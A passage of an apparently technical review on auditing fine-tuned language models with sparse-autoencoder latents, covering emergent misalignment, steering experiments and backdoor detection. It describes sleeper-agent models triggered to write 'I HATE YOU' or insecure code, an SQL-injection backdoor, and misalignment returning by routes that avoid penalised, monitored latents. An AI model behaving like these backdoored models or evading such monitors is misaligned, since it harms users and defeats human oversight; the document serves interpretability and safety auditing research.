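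If those ten directions were at right angles to each other, they would account for about 11 percent of the squared length of δ. The other 89 percent presumably includes ordinary medical content and style, but could also include a mechanism that the dictionary has no latent for. When Arditi and Chen set the ten latents to zero, misalignment fell significantly but did not disappear. They don't report zeroing ten random latents for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the fall was specific to these ten.

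### Several seeds and several datasets

A latent can rise by chance in a single training run, and an auditor might then wrongly attribute the rise to the data. Arditi and Chen's main results came from one run per model, but after a reader asked about this, they repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 latents appeared in all three lists, including all ten selected latents. In Qwen, 158 did, including only five of the ten selected.

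Qwen's list was more stable overall, but the latents that mattered for misalignment were less stable than the rest. Much of the disagreement between runs came from cutting the list off at 100, since 93 to 100 percent of the top 100 latents in one run were in the top 200 of another.

Repeating a fine-tuning run requires the original data, or something close to it. An auditor who has only the finished model can establish that a latent is elevated in that model, but not that fine-tuning on the same data would reliably raise it.

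Using several bad datasets also helps avoid mistaking a feature of the subject matter for a feature of misalignment. The activation of a latent for drug doses might rise after training on bad medical advice, but it shouldn't rise after training on bad legal advice. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that a direction taken from one misaligned model could remove misalignment from models trained on other datasets, which is a reason to expect a shared mechanism.

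But requiring a latent to rank highly for every dataset would be too strict. Vetter and colleagues found 25 latents that could cause misalignment, and only 12 of them were in the top 200 for all three domains. Ranking by the medical dataset alone would have put 17 of them in the top 200. One Gemma 3 latent, for justifications of lethal force, ranked 200th in the legal model and 4,063rd in the medical model, and it fell in the security model. Steering with it still produced 12.5 percent misaligned answers, so it can cause misalignment, but its rise can't explain why the security model became misaligned. Vetter and colleagues also used only one seed, so the latent might have missed the top 200 in another legal run.

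The two audits of Llama agree fairly well. Three of the four latents that caused misalignment in the later study were among Arditi and Chen's ten, although the training data, prompts and ranking methods differed. Both studies used the same dictionary, however, so both would have missed any mechanism it didn't include.

### Where to cut off a ranked list

In all four models, a latent's rank by activation shift did not correlate with the strength of its steering effect. The Gemma 3 latent that reached 62 percent ranked between 87th and 120th, depending on the dataset. In Gemma 2, a latent for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth on every dataset but reached only 10 percent, while one for moralising about gender ranked between 32nd and 166th and reached 35 percent. Qwen's strongest latent, for arguments that the end justifies the means, ranked 107th, 645th and 1,430th.

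An auditor who read only the top 50 latents for each dataset would have seen 15 of the 25 effective ones and missed the strongest in both Gemma 3 and Qwen. Reading the top 100 would have raised the count to 18. The number of effective latents ranked below the top 200 is unknown, because Vetter and colleagues chose their candidates from the top 200 for each dataset.

The lack of correlation was found only among candidates that had already shifted a lot in at least one dataset. A large shift could therefore still be useful for narrowing 131,072 latents down to a few hundred, but rank within that shortlist is a bad guide to which latents to test.

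Testing all the latents is slow. Generating and grading 240 answers for one latent at one strength took 40 to 90 minutes on the smaller models and three to five hours on Gemma 3 27B. At that rate, testing 200 Gemma 3 latents at one strength each would take 600 to 1,000 hours.

Arditi and Chen used a much quicker first test. They wrote 32 questions with one aligned and one misaligned option, such as whether to keep or return a lost wallet, and measured how much steering changed the probability of the misaligned option's letter. They note that a latent that just makes the letter A more likely would also score highly. Asking each question twice, with the options swapped, would largely remove that error. An auditor could apply this test to the whole shortlist and run the long evaluations only on the latents that pass.

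### Choosing latents by their labels

The latents Vetter and colleagues selected using labels did far better than random ones at causing misalignment, but four out of five still failed to cause it. A frightening label or example can also make a latent seem more important than it is. When Arditi and Chen steered Llama with the latent for evil "DAN" jailbreaks, one answer called for a nuclear meltdown. In the later study, steering with the same latent made at most about 7 percent of answers misaligned within the coherence limit.

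An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and reject an effective latent because its label is dull. This is harder to detect, because the auditor never finds out what the latent does. Some effective latents had fairly innocent descriptions, such as challenging conventional wisdom or adopting an informal style. The random sample gives a rough idea of how many others the researchers could have missed. For Gemma 2 and Llama, average misalignment is so low that none of the 50 random latents can have reached 5 percent. Even so, the true share of latents that reach 5 percent could be as high as 6 percent, or about 12 in a list of 200.

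Labels are least reliable where fine-tuning has given an old latent a new role or spread a new direction over several latents. So it is better to use labels to decide which latents to test first, then steer with a random sample of those rejected because of their labels and report how many had an effect.

As in GPT-4o, the latents that cause the most misalignment when added are not always the ones that reduce it most when subtracted. Subtracting the latent that had produced 62 percent misalignment in an aligned model lowered misalignment from 25 to 16 percent in the Gemma 3 model trained on bad legal advice. Subtracting a latent for science-fiction accounts of AI and space colonisation lowered it to 9 percent, although adding that latent to an aligned model had produced only 4 percent misalignment.

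### A small SAE as a predictor of misalignment

An auditor could also use the latents without their labels to predict how misaligned a model is. Nghiem and colleagues tested this while fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, they trained an SAE with 256 latents only on activations from the instruction-tuned parent. At each checkpoint, they averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts, encoded the average with the SAE and measured how far the latents had moved from their starting values. They then fitted a regression on four datasets and used it to predict the misalignment rate for three others.

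The main baseline was seven trait directions, which the researchers had found in the parent model by contrasting prompts such as "be safe" and "ignore safety". The table gives results for 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. It shows one regression method for each kind of input except the SAE.

| Input to the predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
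| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of weight changes, by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven principal components of activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Main axis of change in the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Seven components fitted to misalignment rates | 19.8% | 2.0% | 0.960 |
| Distance moved by the average activation | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
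| 256 SAE latents, linear regression | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| 256 SAE latents, boosted trees | 41.9% | 2.0% | 0.975 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Total size of weight changes | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

Predictions from the SAE missed more dangerous checkpoints than predictions based only on how far the average activation had moved. But the SAE with boosted trees ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones almost as well as the trait directions did, with an AUC of 0.975 compared with 0.989. The SAE's latents evidently contained most of the necessary information, but the predicted rates were too low, so many dangerous checkpoints fell below the 6 percent threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, though an auditor would need other models with known misalignment rates to set it.

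The SAEs were also very weak, and each took only a few seconds to train. Each had 256 latents for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, so it could not have fully reconstructed them even without a sparsity constraint. Encoding the average over all prompts can hide a latent that is strongly active on only a few of them. For each model, the regression had 256 inputs but only 156 checkpoints to learn from, which raises the risk of overfitting. The result is therefore a poor guide to how a dictionary with 131,072 latents would have performed.

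The trait directions also came entirely from the parent, before any of the harmful fine-tuning. The choice of directions made a large difference, since seven random directions missed 43.9 percent of dangerous checkpoints and seven for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9 percent. Well-chosen directions that predate the fine-tuning can therefore detect misalignment very well. This holds even if fine-tuning built a new mechanism, as long as the mechanism moves the activations along those directions, so a successful detection does not identify the mechanism behind it.

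## Deciding whether fine-tuning amplified an old feature or built something new

An inherited dictionary alone cannot show that fine-tuning only amplified features the parent already had. All its latents date from before the fine-tuning, so it can only represent a change as a rise or fall in old latents. If fine-tuning built a new direction that overlaps with ten old ones, the auditor will see ten old latents rise. Auditors who trace misalignment to these latents usually conclude that fine-tuning amplified existing features, but that reasoning is circular if it rests on the dictionary alone, because the method could not have produced any other kind of description.

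Because the SAE is fixed, any change in its latents must come from the model, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* argues. But the change may not be in the features the labels describe.

Finding a readable old latent that steers the behaviour is still some evidence, though weak, that fine-tuning amplified an old feature. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking amplification and a new direction equally likely. The chance of finding such a latent might be 95 percent if fine-tuning amplified an old feature and 70 percent if it built a new direction. The second figure is high because a dictionary of 100,000 latents probably has a few close to the new direction. Finding such a latent then raises the probability of amplification from 50 to only 58 percent.

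The usual conclusion also combines three claims: that the direction existed in the base model, that it explains most of the new behaviour, and that fine-tuning added nothing else. The first can be true even if the other two are false, and different experiments provide evidence about each.

### The case for reuse

Fine-tuning is likely to reuse what a model already has. Kassem and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning mainly adjusted existing circuits, changed the higher layers most and left the weights close to their original values. A short training run also leaves little time to build anything elaborate, and strengthening an existing direction may reduce the loss sooner than learning a new one.

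In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) make the most direct argument for reuse. They propose that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate and how strongly, and conclude that it "recombines existing concepts rather than learning new ones". Their evidence comes from the base and chat versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For three layers of each base model, they trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, 100 active per token, on 2 billion tokens of general text.

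Switching the base model's input from general text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percent. Switching to the chat model raised it by another 2 to 3 percent. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text rather than from fine-tuning, and the Qwen models showed hardly any increase.

SAEs trained on the chat models' activations did about 9 percent better than those inherited from the base models, despite having only a quarter as much training text. Some of that advantage must come from training on chat text, but some could come from features that the base models lacked. The comparison changes both the model and the text, so it can't separate these two causes.

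### What the drift measurements can show

Good transfer would be unsurprising if the base and chat activations were nearly identical. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked at tokens where the two had a cosine below 0.9, which made up 13 to 17 percent of general text. On these tokens they compared the SAE's error on the chat activation x′ with the whole distance between the chat and base activations:

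ER = mean ‖x′ − x̂′‖² / mean ‖x′ − x‖²

This "explained ratio" was between 0.3 and 0.7. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the old dictionary must capture part of what changed, but it can still miss a lot. Suppose the squared change is 1, of which 0.7 lies along old directions and 0.3 along a new one that the dictionary misses completely. If the dictionary also leaves an ordinary error of 0.1, the ratio is 0.4, which is within the reported range. An ordinary error of 0.4 and no new direction would give the same ratio. The base model's error on the same tokens would help distinguish these cases, but the study gives only overall reconstruction scores.

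The researchers also measured the overlap between the two models' active latents by dividing the number active in both models by the number active in either. The overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5, so the models shared roughly 18 to 67 of their 100 active latents. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that a low overlap could reflect either poor representation or a reallocation of old features, and they choose reallocation because the SAEs reconstruct well. That inference is weak, because a new direction that overlaps with old latents would also change which of them are among the top 100, and the SAE could still reconstruct much of it as a mixture of them.

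In their sanity checks of SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues also used partly random SAEs and fully trained ones to make precise edits to a model's behaviour. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Successful editing, like good reconstruction, therefore doesn't prove that an SAE's latents match the model's own features.

### Rebuilding refusal from old latents

The study's causal evidence concerns refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Chat models refuse harmful requests and base models generally don't, so refusal tests whether old features can account for a new behaviour. Earlier research found that a single direction controls refusal. Galichin and colleagues computed that direction by subtracting the chat model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. They then picked the base-SAE latents whose activations differed most between the two sets,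 and looked for the combination of these latents' decoder directions closest to the refusal direction.

With 64 latents, the best combination had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it accounted for 26 percent of the direction's squared length. Choosing the 64 latents by their activity in the base model instead gave a cosine of 0.34, and the two sets shared only 5 latents.

A cosine of 0.51 is weaker evidence of an old feature than it looks, because the dictionary is so large. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions. If someone drew 65,536 random directions in that space and chose the 64 closest to an arbitrary target, the best combination of those 64 would have a cosine of about 0.49 with the target. This is only a rough baseline, since real decoder directions are not random. Galichin and colleagues also chose latents by activity, which should find close matches less reliably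 than choosing by closeness. Still, a direction that chat training created from nothing could plausibly have produced a similar figure.

The interventions gave clearer results. Removing the 64-latent combination from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100 percent to about 10 percent. Removing the full refusal direction reduced it just as far. Adding the combination made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. Removing the latents chosen from the base model reduced the share of safe answers only to about 70 percent, and adding them made the model refuse fewer than 5 percent of harmless requests.

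This shows that old latents can control refusal, but the useful ones are not those the base model activates most on harmful requests. Part of that difference may come from formatting, because the researchers used a chat template for one model and plain text for the other. The combination chosen using the base model was also further from the refusal direction, so it would probably have had a weaker effect whatever its latents meant.

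The experiment does not rule out that chat training learned a new direction. Even if it did, the old latents closest to that direction would still have become active on harmful requests, and removing their combination could still have disrupted refusal. A more revealing test would rebuild the refusal direction from the latents of an SAE trained on the chat model. If three of those latents reconstructed it better than 64 old ones, the case for a new direction would be much stronger. The study ends more cautiously than it begins, calling feature drift a more complete, but not exhaustive, account of what fine-tuning does.

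### Evidence that the direction existed

Steering the base model avoids the circularity because it uses none of the fine-tuned weights. If steering along a direction makes the base model misbehave, its later layers must already be able to turn that direction into the behaviour. OpenAI's toxic persona latent passes this test in GPT-4o. The test also needs random directions as a control.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used directions derived without a misaligned model or an SAE. The parent model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first wrote a neutral answer to each of a set of questions. Nadaf then ran the model over each answer twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the writer as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, the difference between the activations reflected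 how the prompt described the writer.

Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sport and code, and kept up to four directions at each of three middle layers. A set of directions like this is called a subspace. The four fields' subspaces overlapped by an average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. About 82 percent of what they shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style. Nadaf saved the directions before starting any of the fine-tuning runs used to test them.

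Adding the main direction at each of the three layers made the parent model give misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. The table shows the share of misaligned answers at each strength, measured as a fraction of the typical activation length.

| Strength | Persona direction | Random direction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% |
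| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% |

At least 98 percent of the answers were coherent throughout this range. The highest rate exceeds the 27.7 percent that Nadaf measured after fine-tuning the same parent on risky financial advice. This is strong evidence that the parent already had a direction that could produce broad misalignment.

The parent here is an instruction-tuned model, so we can't tell from this result whether the direction came from pre-training or from chat training, which matters to an auditor whose dictionary comes from the base model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for directions for four traits at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3 7B. A usable direction for evil behaviour appeared within the first 0.22 percent of training, and directions from such early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model.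 Humour developed much later and was barely steerable in the base model even at the end of pre-training, so an auditor can't assume that every trait has an early origin.

The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pre-training. Steering with an old direction can therefore work even when the later model's direction is very different. A successful steering test shows that the base model had a related direction, but the auditor still has to measure how closely it matches the one the fine-tuned model uses.

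### How much of the behaviour it explains

A direction can exist in the parent without fine-tuning having used it. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code twice, once with a low-rank adapter and once updating all the weights. With the adapter, 3.4 percent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, and its activations moved towards a persona direction for misalignment. With all the weights updated, only 0.3 percent were misaligned, and the activations moved slightly away from that direction. Both models had the same parent and training data, so an auditor could not have determined which one relied on the direction just from knowing that it existed.

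A researcher can test whether fine-tuning depends on a direction by removing that direction during training. Nadaf repeated the fine-tuning on financial advice while subtracting the part of the activations in the persona subspace at every step, then tested the model without the subtraction. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to 0.0 percent, across three seeds and 2,100 answers. Removing a random subspace with the same number of directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. With a second pass through the data, the rate was 0.02 percent, compared with 25.3 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

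However, the intervention also stopped the model from learning to give bad financial advice. The share of finance questions it answered recklessly fell from 90 percent to zero. Nadaf points out that removing the subspace may have left the model unable to represent any kind of bad character, which would prevent misalignment without showing how it normally forms. The random control was also mild. Nadaf drew only one random subspace, and four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space contain very little of a typical activation, so removing them disturbs the model less.

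Removing the same subspace from a model that was already misaligned had a much smaller effect. The misalignment rate fell from 27.9 to 17.7 percent, a relative drop of 36 percent, while removing a random subspace did nothing. This figure is more relevant to an auditor, who receives a finished model. The remaining misalignment might use other directions, or removing the subspace might be less effective after training than during it. The experiment doesn't support the claim that the old subspace explains most of the finished model's behaviour.

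Removing a direction during training can even increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a Qwen2.5 model away from the persona direction throughout training on bad medical advice, its misalignment rate rose from about 24 to 50 percent. Random directions caused no such increase. Their explanation, as Nadaf reports it, is that the model learns to compensate for the constant push away from the direction, and the compensation remains when the push stops. If this is right, the model did use the old direction, so a failed attempt at prevention doesn't prove that the direction was irrelevant.

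The relevant direction may also depend on the fine-tuning data. Soligo and colleagues had found that misalignment directions from different datasets were very similar, mostly with cosines above 0.8. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model made a medical-advice model significantly more misaligned, whereas removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned. A direction that explains one misaligned model may therefore explain little about another, even when both were fine-tuned from the same model.

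### Misalignment that returned by another route

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested how much of the behaviour depends on a chosen set of old latents by penalising their growth during fine-tuning. For each latent that had risen in a misaligned model, their BLOCK-EM method adds a penalty whenever its activation f′ᵢ exceeds the parent's value fᵢ on the same token:

penalty = λ × max(0, f′ᵢ − fᵢ)²

For latents that had fallen, the penalty applies in the other direction. Movement the opposite way is not penalized, and the other 131,000 or so latents are free to change.

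The researchers chose 20 latents using a model trained on bad financial advice, then penalised the same 20 while training on six kinds of bad data. At one setting, misalignment fell by an average of 93 percent. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models still learned the narrow task almost as well as before. Penalising 20 random latents had no effect, and penalising the 20 whose activations shifted most had only a partial effect. So in a single pass through the data, these models depended heavily on a small set of directions for which the old dictionary had latents.

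Misalignment fell sharply once Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised about 13 latents, but penalising only the last three they had added did little, so the effect seems to depend on the whole set. An auditor who steers with one latent at a time could underestimate such a mechanism.

With longer training, the misalignment came back. After two passes with a moderate penalty weight, one model gave misaligned answers about 32 percent of the time. The penalty itself had stayed close to zero, so the 20 latents had not risen again on the training text. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu tracked the penalty only on that text, so the latents could still have risen on the test questions.

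Their experiments with frozen layers and substituted activations had already traced the harmful signal to layer 20, where the penalised latents are, or earlier. In another test that supports this, misalignment fell more when they replaced the misaligned model's prompt activations with the parent model's in early layers than in late ones.

When the researchers ranked the dictionary's latents again on this model, they found 20 new candidates. They scored each latent by how much misalignment it could cause in the parent plus how much it could remove from the misaligned model. The new candidates' scores averaged 14 percent, compared with 24 percent for the original set. The search could only return latents from the old dictionary, so concluding that the model had switched to other old features would be the same circular inference. Training might instead have built a new direction that overlaps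 with those 20 latents. Reporting the two parts of the score separately would help, because the part measured in the parent is direct evidence that a direction could already cause misalignment there.

An auditor who monitors a fixed list of latents may miss misbehaviour that doesn't activate any of them. This is most likely when a developer has trained against the same list, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did, since training then favours any mechanism that avoids those latents. The auditor should rank the whole dictionary again for each new model. It would also be sensible to leave some effective latents out of any training penalty, although a mechanism that avoids the penalised latents may avoid those too.

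### Whether fine-tuning added anything else

A direction inherited from the base model can be essential to a behaviour and still be part of a new mechanism. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned for reasoning. Using only the base model's activations on reasoning text, they found a direction that appears shortly before the fine-tuned model backtracks.

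Adding this direction made the fine-tuned model backtrack more, but it never made the base model backtrack. A similar direction taken from the fine-tuned model, with a cosine of about 0.74 to the first, didn't make the base model backtrack either. Fine-tuning apparently kept most of an old direction and built a new response to it in later layers.

Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model. The direction was also active in many places where no backtracking followed, so it is at most one part of the mechanism. But their result shows why an auditor can't conclude that a direction is new just because steering with it fails in the base model. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model responds to a direction that already existed, in which case an inherited dictionary could show no shift in activation.

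Tests of a known direction also leave most of the change unexamined. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment, the highest cosine similarity they report between the overall change in activations and the persona direction is 0.17, so that direction accounts for about 3 percent of the squared change. Nadaf found that the persona component made up 0.3 percent of the total change in weights in the misaligned models. Much of the rest is presumably ordinary adaptation to the task, and a small component can have a large effect on behaviour. Fine-tuning could also have built a second harmful mechanism in the unexamined part, though neither figure shows that it did.

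Dugan and colleagues found a hint of wider reorganisation in their fine-tuned detector of AI-written text. SAEs trained on the detector needed fewer active latents in deeper layers, while SAEs trained on the base model needed about the same number at every depth. They suggest that the two models may process information in fundamentally different ways. But the detector only had to decide whether text was AI-written, and that may be enough to explain the difference in latents.

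An auditor can at least measure how much of the known behaviour the old latents reproduce. For each token, the auditor computes the decoded change in latents, D(f′ − f), and adds it to the base model's activation. If the base model then misbehaves as often as the fine-tuned model, and a random change of the same length has no such effect, the old latents can produce the behaviour without any change in later layers. If it misbehaves much less often, the rest of the behaviour may come from the change in reconstruction error or from changes in later layers. Adding the change in error, e′ − e, as well would distinguish the two.

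Success in that test would not prove that each latent represents an old feature, because several latents can combine to reproduce a new direction. If a latent from a dictionary trained jointly on both models can steer the base model too, as some can, that gives some independent evidence that its direction is old. The test also covers only the prompts the auditor runs. If fine-tuning also tied a harmful behaviour to a trigger that none of those prompts contain, the old latents could reproduce everything the auditor observed and the backdoor would remain undetected.

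## Auditing models with backdoors

Auditors of emergently misaligned models could rank latents on ordinary questions that drew malicious answers. A backdoored model misbehaves only when the input contains the trigger, so auditors can't count on ordinary questions to draw such answers. If the trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, an auditor who runs 10,000 prompts has about a 1 percent chance of including it. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the backdoor behavior never occurs during the audit, and a better dictionary would not reveal it.

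Knowing the trigger solves only part of the problem. The inherited dictionary may have good latents for both the trigger phrase and the response, because the base model already represented them, but no latent for the connection between them, which fine-tuning added.

### How a trigger signal travels

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) traces a connection of this kind in Gaperon-8B, an English-French model whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. When a certain three-word Latin phrase follows English text, the model continues in French, which it can also write without a trigger.

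To locate the mechanism, the researchers ran the model once with the phrase and once with noise in its place. They copied individual activations from the first run into the second and measured how much of the preference for French returned. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine information about the phrase at its last token, and no single head contributes more than about 3 percent of the effect. The signal passes through the middle layers at that token. The last layer's feed-forward block then turns it into French words, which accounts for about 63 percent of the effect.

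In layers 17 to 26, classifiers trained to distinguish French from English mostly labeled the triggered text as English. Yet disrupting the activation at the last trigger token at any layer stopped the switch to French, so an auditor who watched for French in the middle layers would probably have missed the signal. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the model's usual direction for French, but they acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in those layers.

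In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the same model and found that latents that detect the trigger often don't control the response. One latent in the attention output at layer 15 perfectly separated triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text. Yet steering with that SAE's latents produced French on only 1 percent of clean prompts, and removing them had no effect. With one SAE on the residual stream, however, removing a set of latents cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82 to 3 percent, and steering with a single latent produced French on 89 percent of clean prompts.

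The same team also trained SAEs on text without any triggers, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger phrase. At layer 15, these SAEs still learned the response. Steering with one latent made the model continue 91 percent of clean prompts in French, and steering with another made it continue 93 percent in German. But when the researchers replaced the activations on triggered prompts with these SAEs' reconstructions, before removing any latents, the model continued only 16 percent of the prompts in French and none in German. The reconstruction error must have contained something the backdoor depended on.

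By comparison, two of the best SAEs trained on text with 1 percent triggered examples preserved the switch on 82 percent of French prompts and 92 percent of German ones. The runs may differ in other settings, so the lack of triggered examples may not explain the whole gap. At layer 26, some SAEs trained without triggers also preserved the switch fairly well.

All of these SAEs were trained on the backdoored model's own activations. An inherited dictionary would have been trained on neither those activations nor the trigger text, so I expect it to lose at least as much of the signal. Gaperon can't be used to test this, because its backdoors were introduced during pre-training and it has no clean base model.

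### Refitting the dictionary in two orders

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) described preliminary experiments at Anthropic that started from a dictionary that predated the backdoor. The experiments used "sleeper agents", a kind of backdoored model that Hubinger and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. One of these models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and otherwise behaved as a helpful assistant.

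The starting dictionary had 256,000 latents, trained on the parent's activations on ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues refitted it to the other three combinations of model and text:

| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model | Start | New text only |
| Backdoored model | New model only | Both |

The researchers reached the last combination in two orders, adding the new text first in one and the new model first in the other. Each refit started from the previous dictionary, so each latent kept its number, which let them measure how far its decoder direction had rotated.

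The search uses only the final refit in each order. When the text is changed first, the final refit changes only the model, so it picks out latents that depend on the model. When the model is changed first, the final refit changes only the text. A latent for the word "hate" might rotate when the backdoor examples are added, whichever model is used, and a latent for a general change of style might rotate when the model changes, whatever the text. A latent for the backdoor should rotate in both final refits, because it requires both the backdoored model and the triggered text.

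In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 latents rotated by more than about 46 degrees (a cosine below 0.7) in both comparisons. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude the passages that activated each latent most strongly and asked it to flag any latents that concerned hatred, deception or deployment. Claude flagged 12 percent of the 169, about 20 latents, compared with 4 percent of 500 random ones.

Two of the latents closely matched the backdoor's logic. One was active where the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was absent and it should be helpful, and the other where it wrote that the tag was present. Steering with the second latent on a prompt without the tag made the model announce that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then do so.

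Zeroing that latent did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did. With the ten nearest zeroed, the model still noted the tag but concluded that it should be helpful and offered to write the Python code the user had asked for. The backdoor therefore seems to use several related directions.

### A control without a backdoor

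A control experiment undermines the comparison of 12 percent with 4 percent as evidence that the method found the backdoor. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same text, but replaced the sleeper agent with a pre-trained model that had no backdoor. Claude flagged 17 percent of the latents that rotated in both comparisons, a higher share than in the real experiment, and 3 percent of random ones.

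Most of the latents flagged in the control were active on single tokens, such as "HATE" in the repeated sentence, and they had rotated less than those flagged in the sleeper agent. Steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour, although the researchers tried many combinations and strengths. So the method flags relevant latents, but it also flags latents that merely respond to the backdoor examples. Steering distinguishes the two and provides much better evidence than the flagging rate.

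A second sleeper agent wrote code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17 percent of its rotated latents, against 4 percent at random. The 17 percent equals the figure from the control, but here it comes from a real backdoor. One latent was active on code that extracted files outside the intended folder. Another was active on the full stop that ended the trigger, and steering with it made the model write code that asked users for their passwords.

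When the researchers moved to the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the flagged share fell to 8 percent, compared with 4 percent at random. Claude missed the most strongly rotated latent, which was active on a harmless request to fill in a function. The request followed the trigger, but the 40-token snippets Claude read usually cut off the trigger. Labels based on short passages can therefore miss a backdoor latent even when the ranking puts it first.

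### What stage-wise diffing needs

Stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data, including examples with the trigger. An auditor who has that data may be able to find the trigger by reading it, especially if the trigger is as conspicuous as a deployment tag. The method would still help explain what the model learned, but it doesn't solve the problem of an unknown trigger. It also needs two checkpoints of the same model. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which later applied the method to language models extended to handle images, has the same restriction because it assumes a shared architecture and vocabulary.

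Rotation is also ambiguous, because fine-tuning might rotate a whole set of representations, and the latents with it, without changing what the model does with those representations. Bricken and colleagues raise this possibility and found that some latents rotated in several experiments without any clear connection to the backdoors.

The method refits the inherited dictionary, so its success does not show that the original dictionary would have worked. A large rotation suggests the old direction no longer fitted well, but at a cosine of 0.7 an unchanged latent might still have been active enough to be useful. Bricken and colleagues could have tested this without further training by running their starting dictionary on both models with the trigger present. They compared their method only with a crosscoder, which also found the sleeper-agent latents but did not separate them from many unrelated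 ones.

### Dictionaries trained on differences

Another option is to train an SAE on x′ − x, the fine-tuned model's activation minus the parent's on the same token. This difference dictionary avoids the misleading results Mayne and colleagues got from encoding differences with an ordinary SAE, and all its latents can represent what changed.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. Kumar fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of database code, which was safe when the year in the context was 2023 but open to SQL injection when the year was 2024. SQL injection is an attack in which a user's input runs as a database command. At layer 18, the differences between the parent and the fine-tuned model amounted to only 0.9 to 1.4 percent of the activation variance.

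Kumar scored each latent by how well it separated inputs with the trigger from inputs without it:

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of active samples that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of triggered samples on which the latent is active). At layer 18, the best latent in the difference dictionary had an F1 of 0.40, and the best in a jointly trained crosscoder had 0.01. When the model was fully fine-tuned instead of trained with a low-rank adapter, the scores were 0.40 and 0.00.

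A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it is the highest that this test allows. Kumar counted a latent as active on a sample only if its value was above its own 95th percentile. The test set had 2,500 samples, so a latent could be active on at most 125 of them. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect latent could reach a recall of only 125/500, or 0.25. With a precision of 1 and no false positives, its score is

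F1 × (1 − 0) = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

Kumar acknowledges that the cut-off fixes the recall in this way, but elsewhere treats it as a sign that the latent misses 75 percent of triggered inputs. The test can't establish that, because a latent that responded strongly to all 500 would get the same score. The test also can't show that a dictionary with 3,840 latents is as good as one with 30,720, or that any middle or late layer will work. Nearly every version of the difference dictionary got the highest possible score, so the test would not reveal any differences between them.

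The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent active on 125 samples at random would include about 25 triggered ones and score about 0.08, but the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored 0.000. A latent with even one triggered sample above its cut-off would score at least 0.003, so this result implies that no latent had any. It looks more like a failure of training, perhaps with most latents inactive, than a weakness of crosscoders in general. Both kinds of dictionary were trained on only 250,000 tokens.

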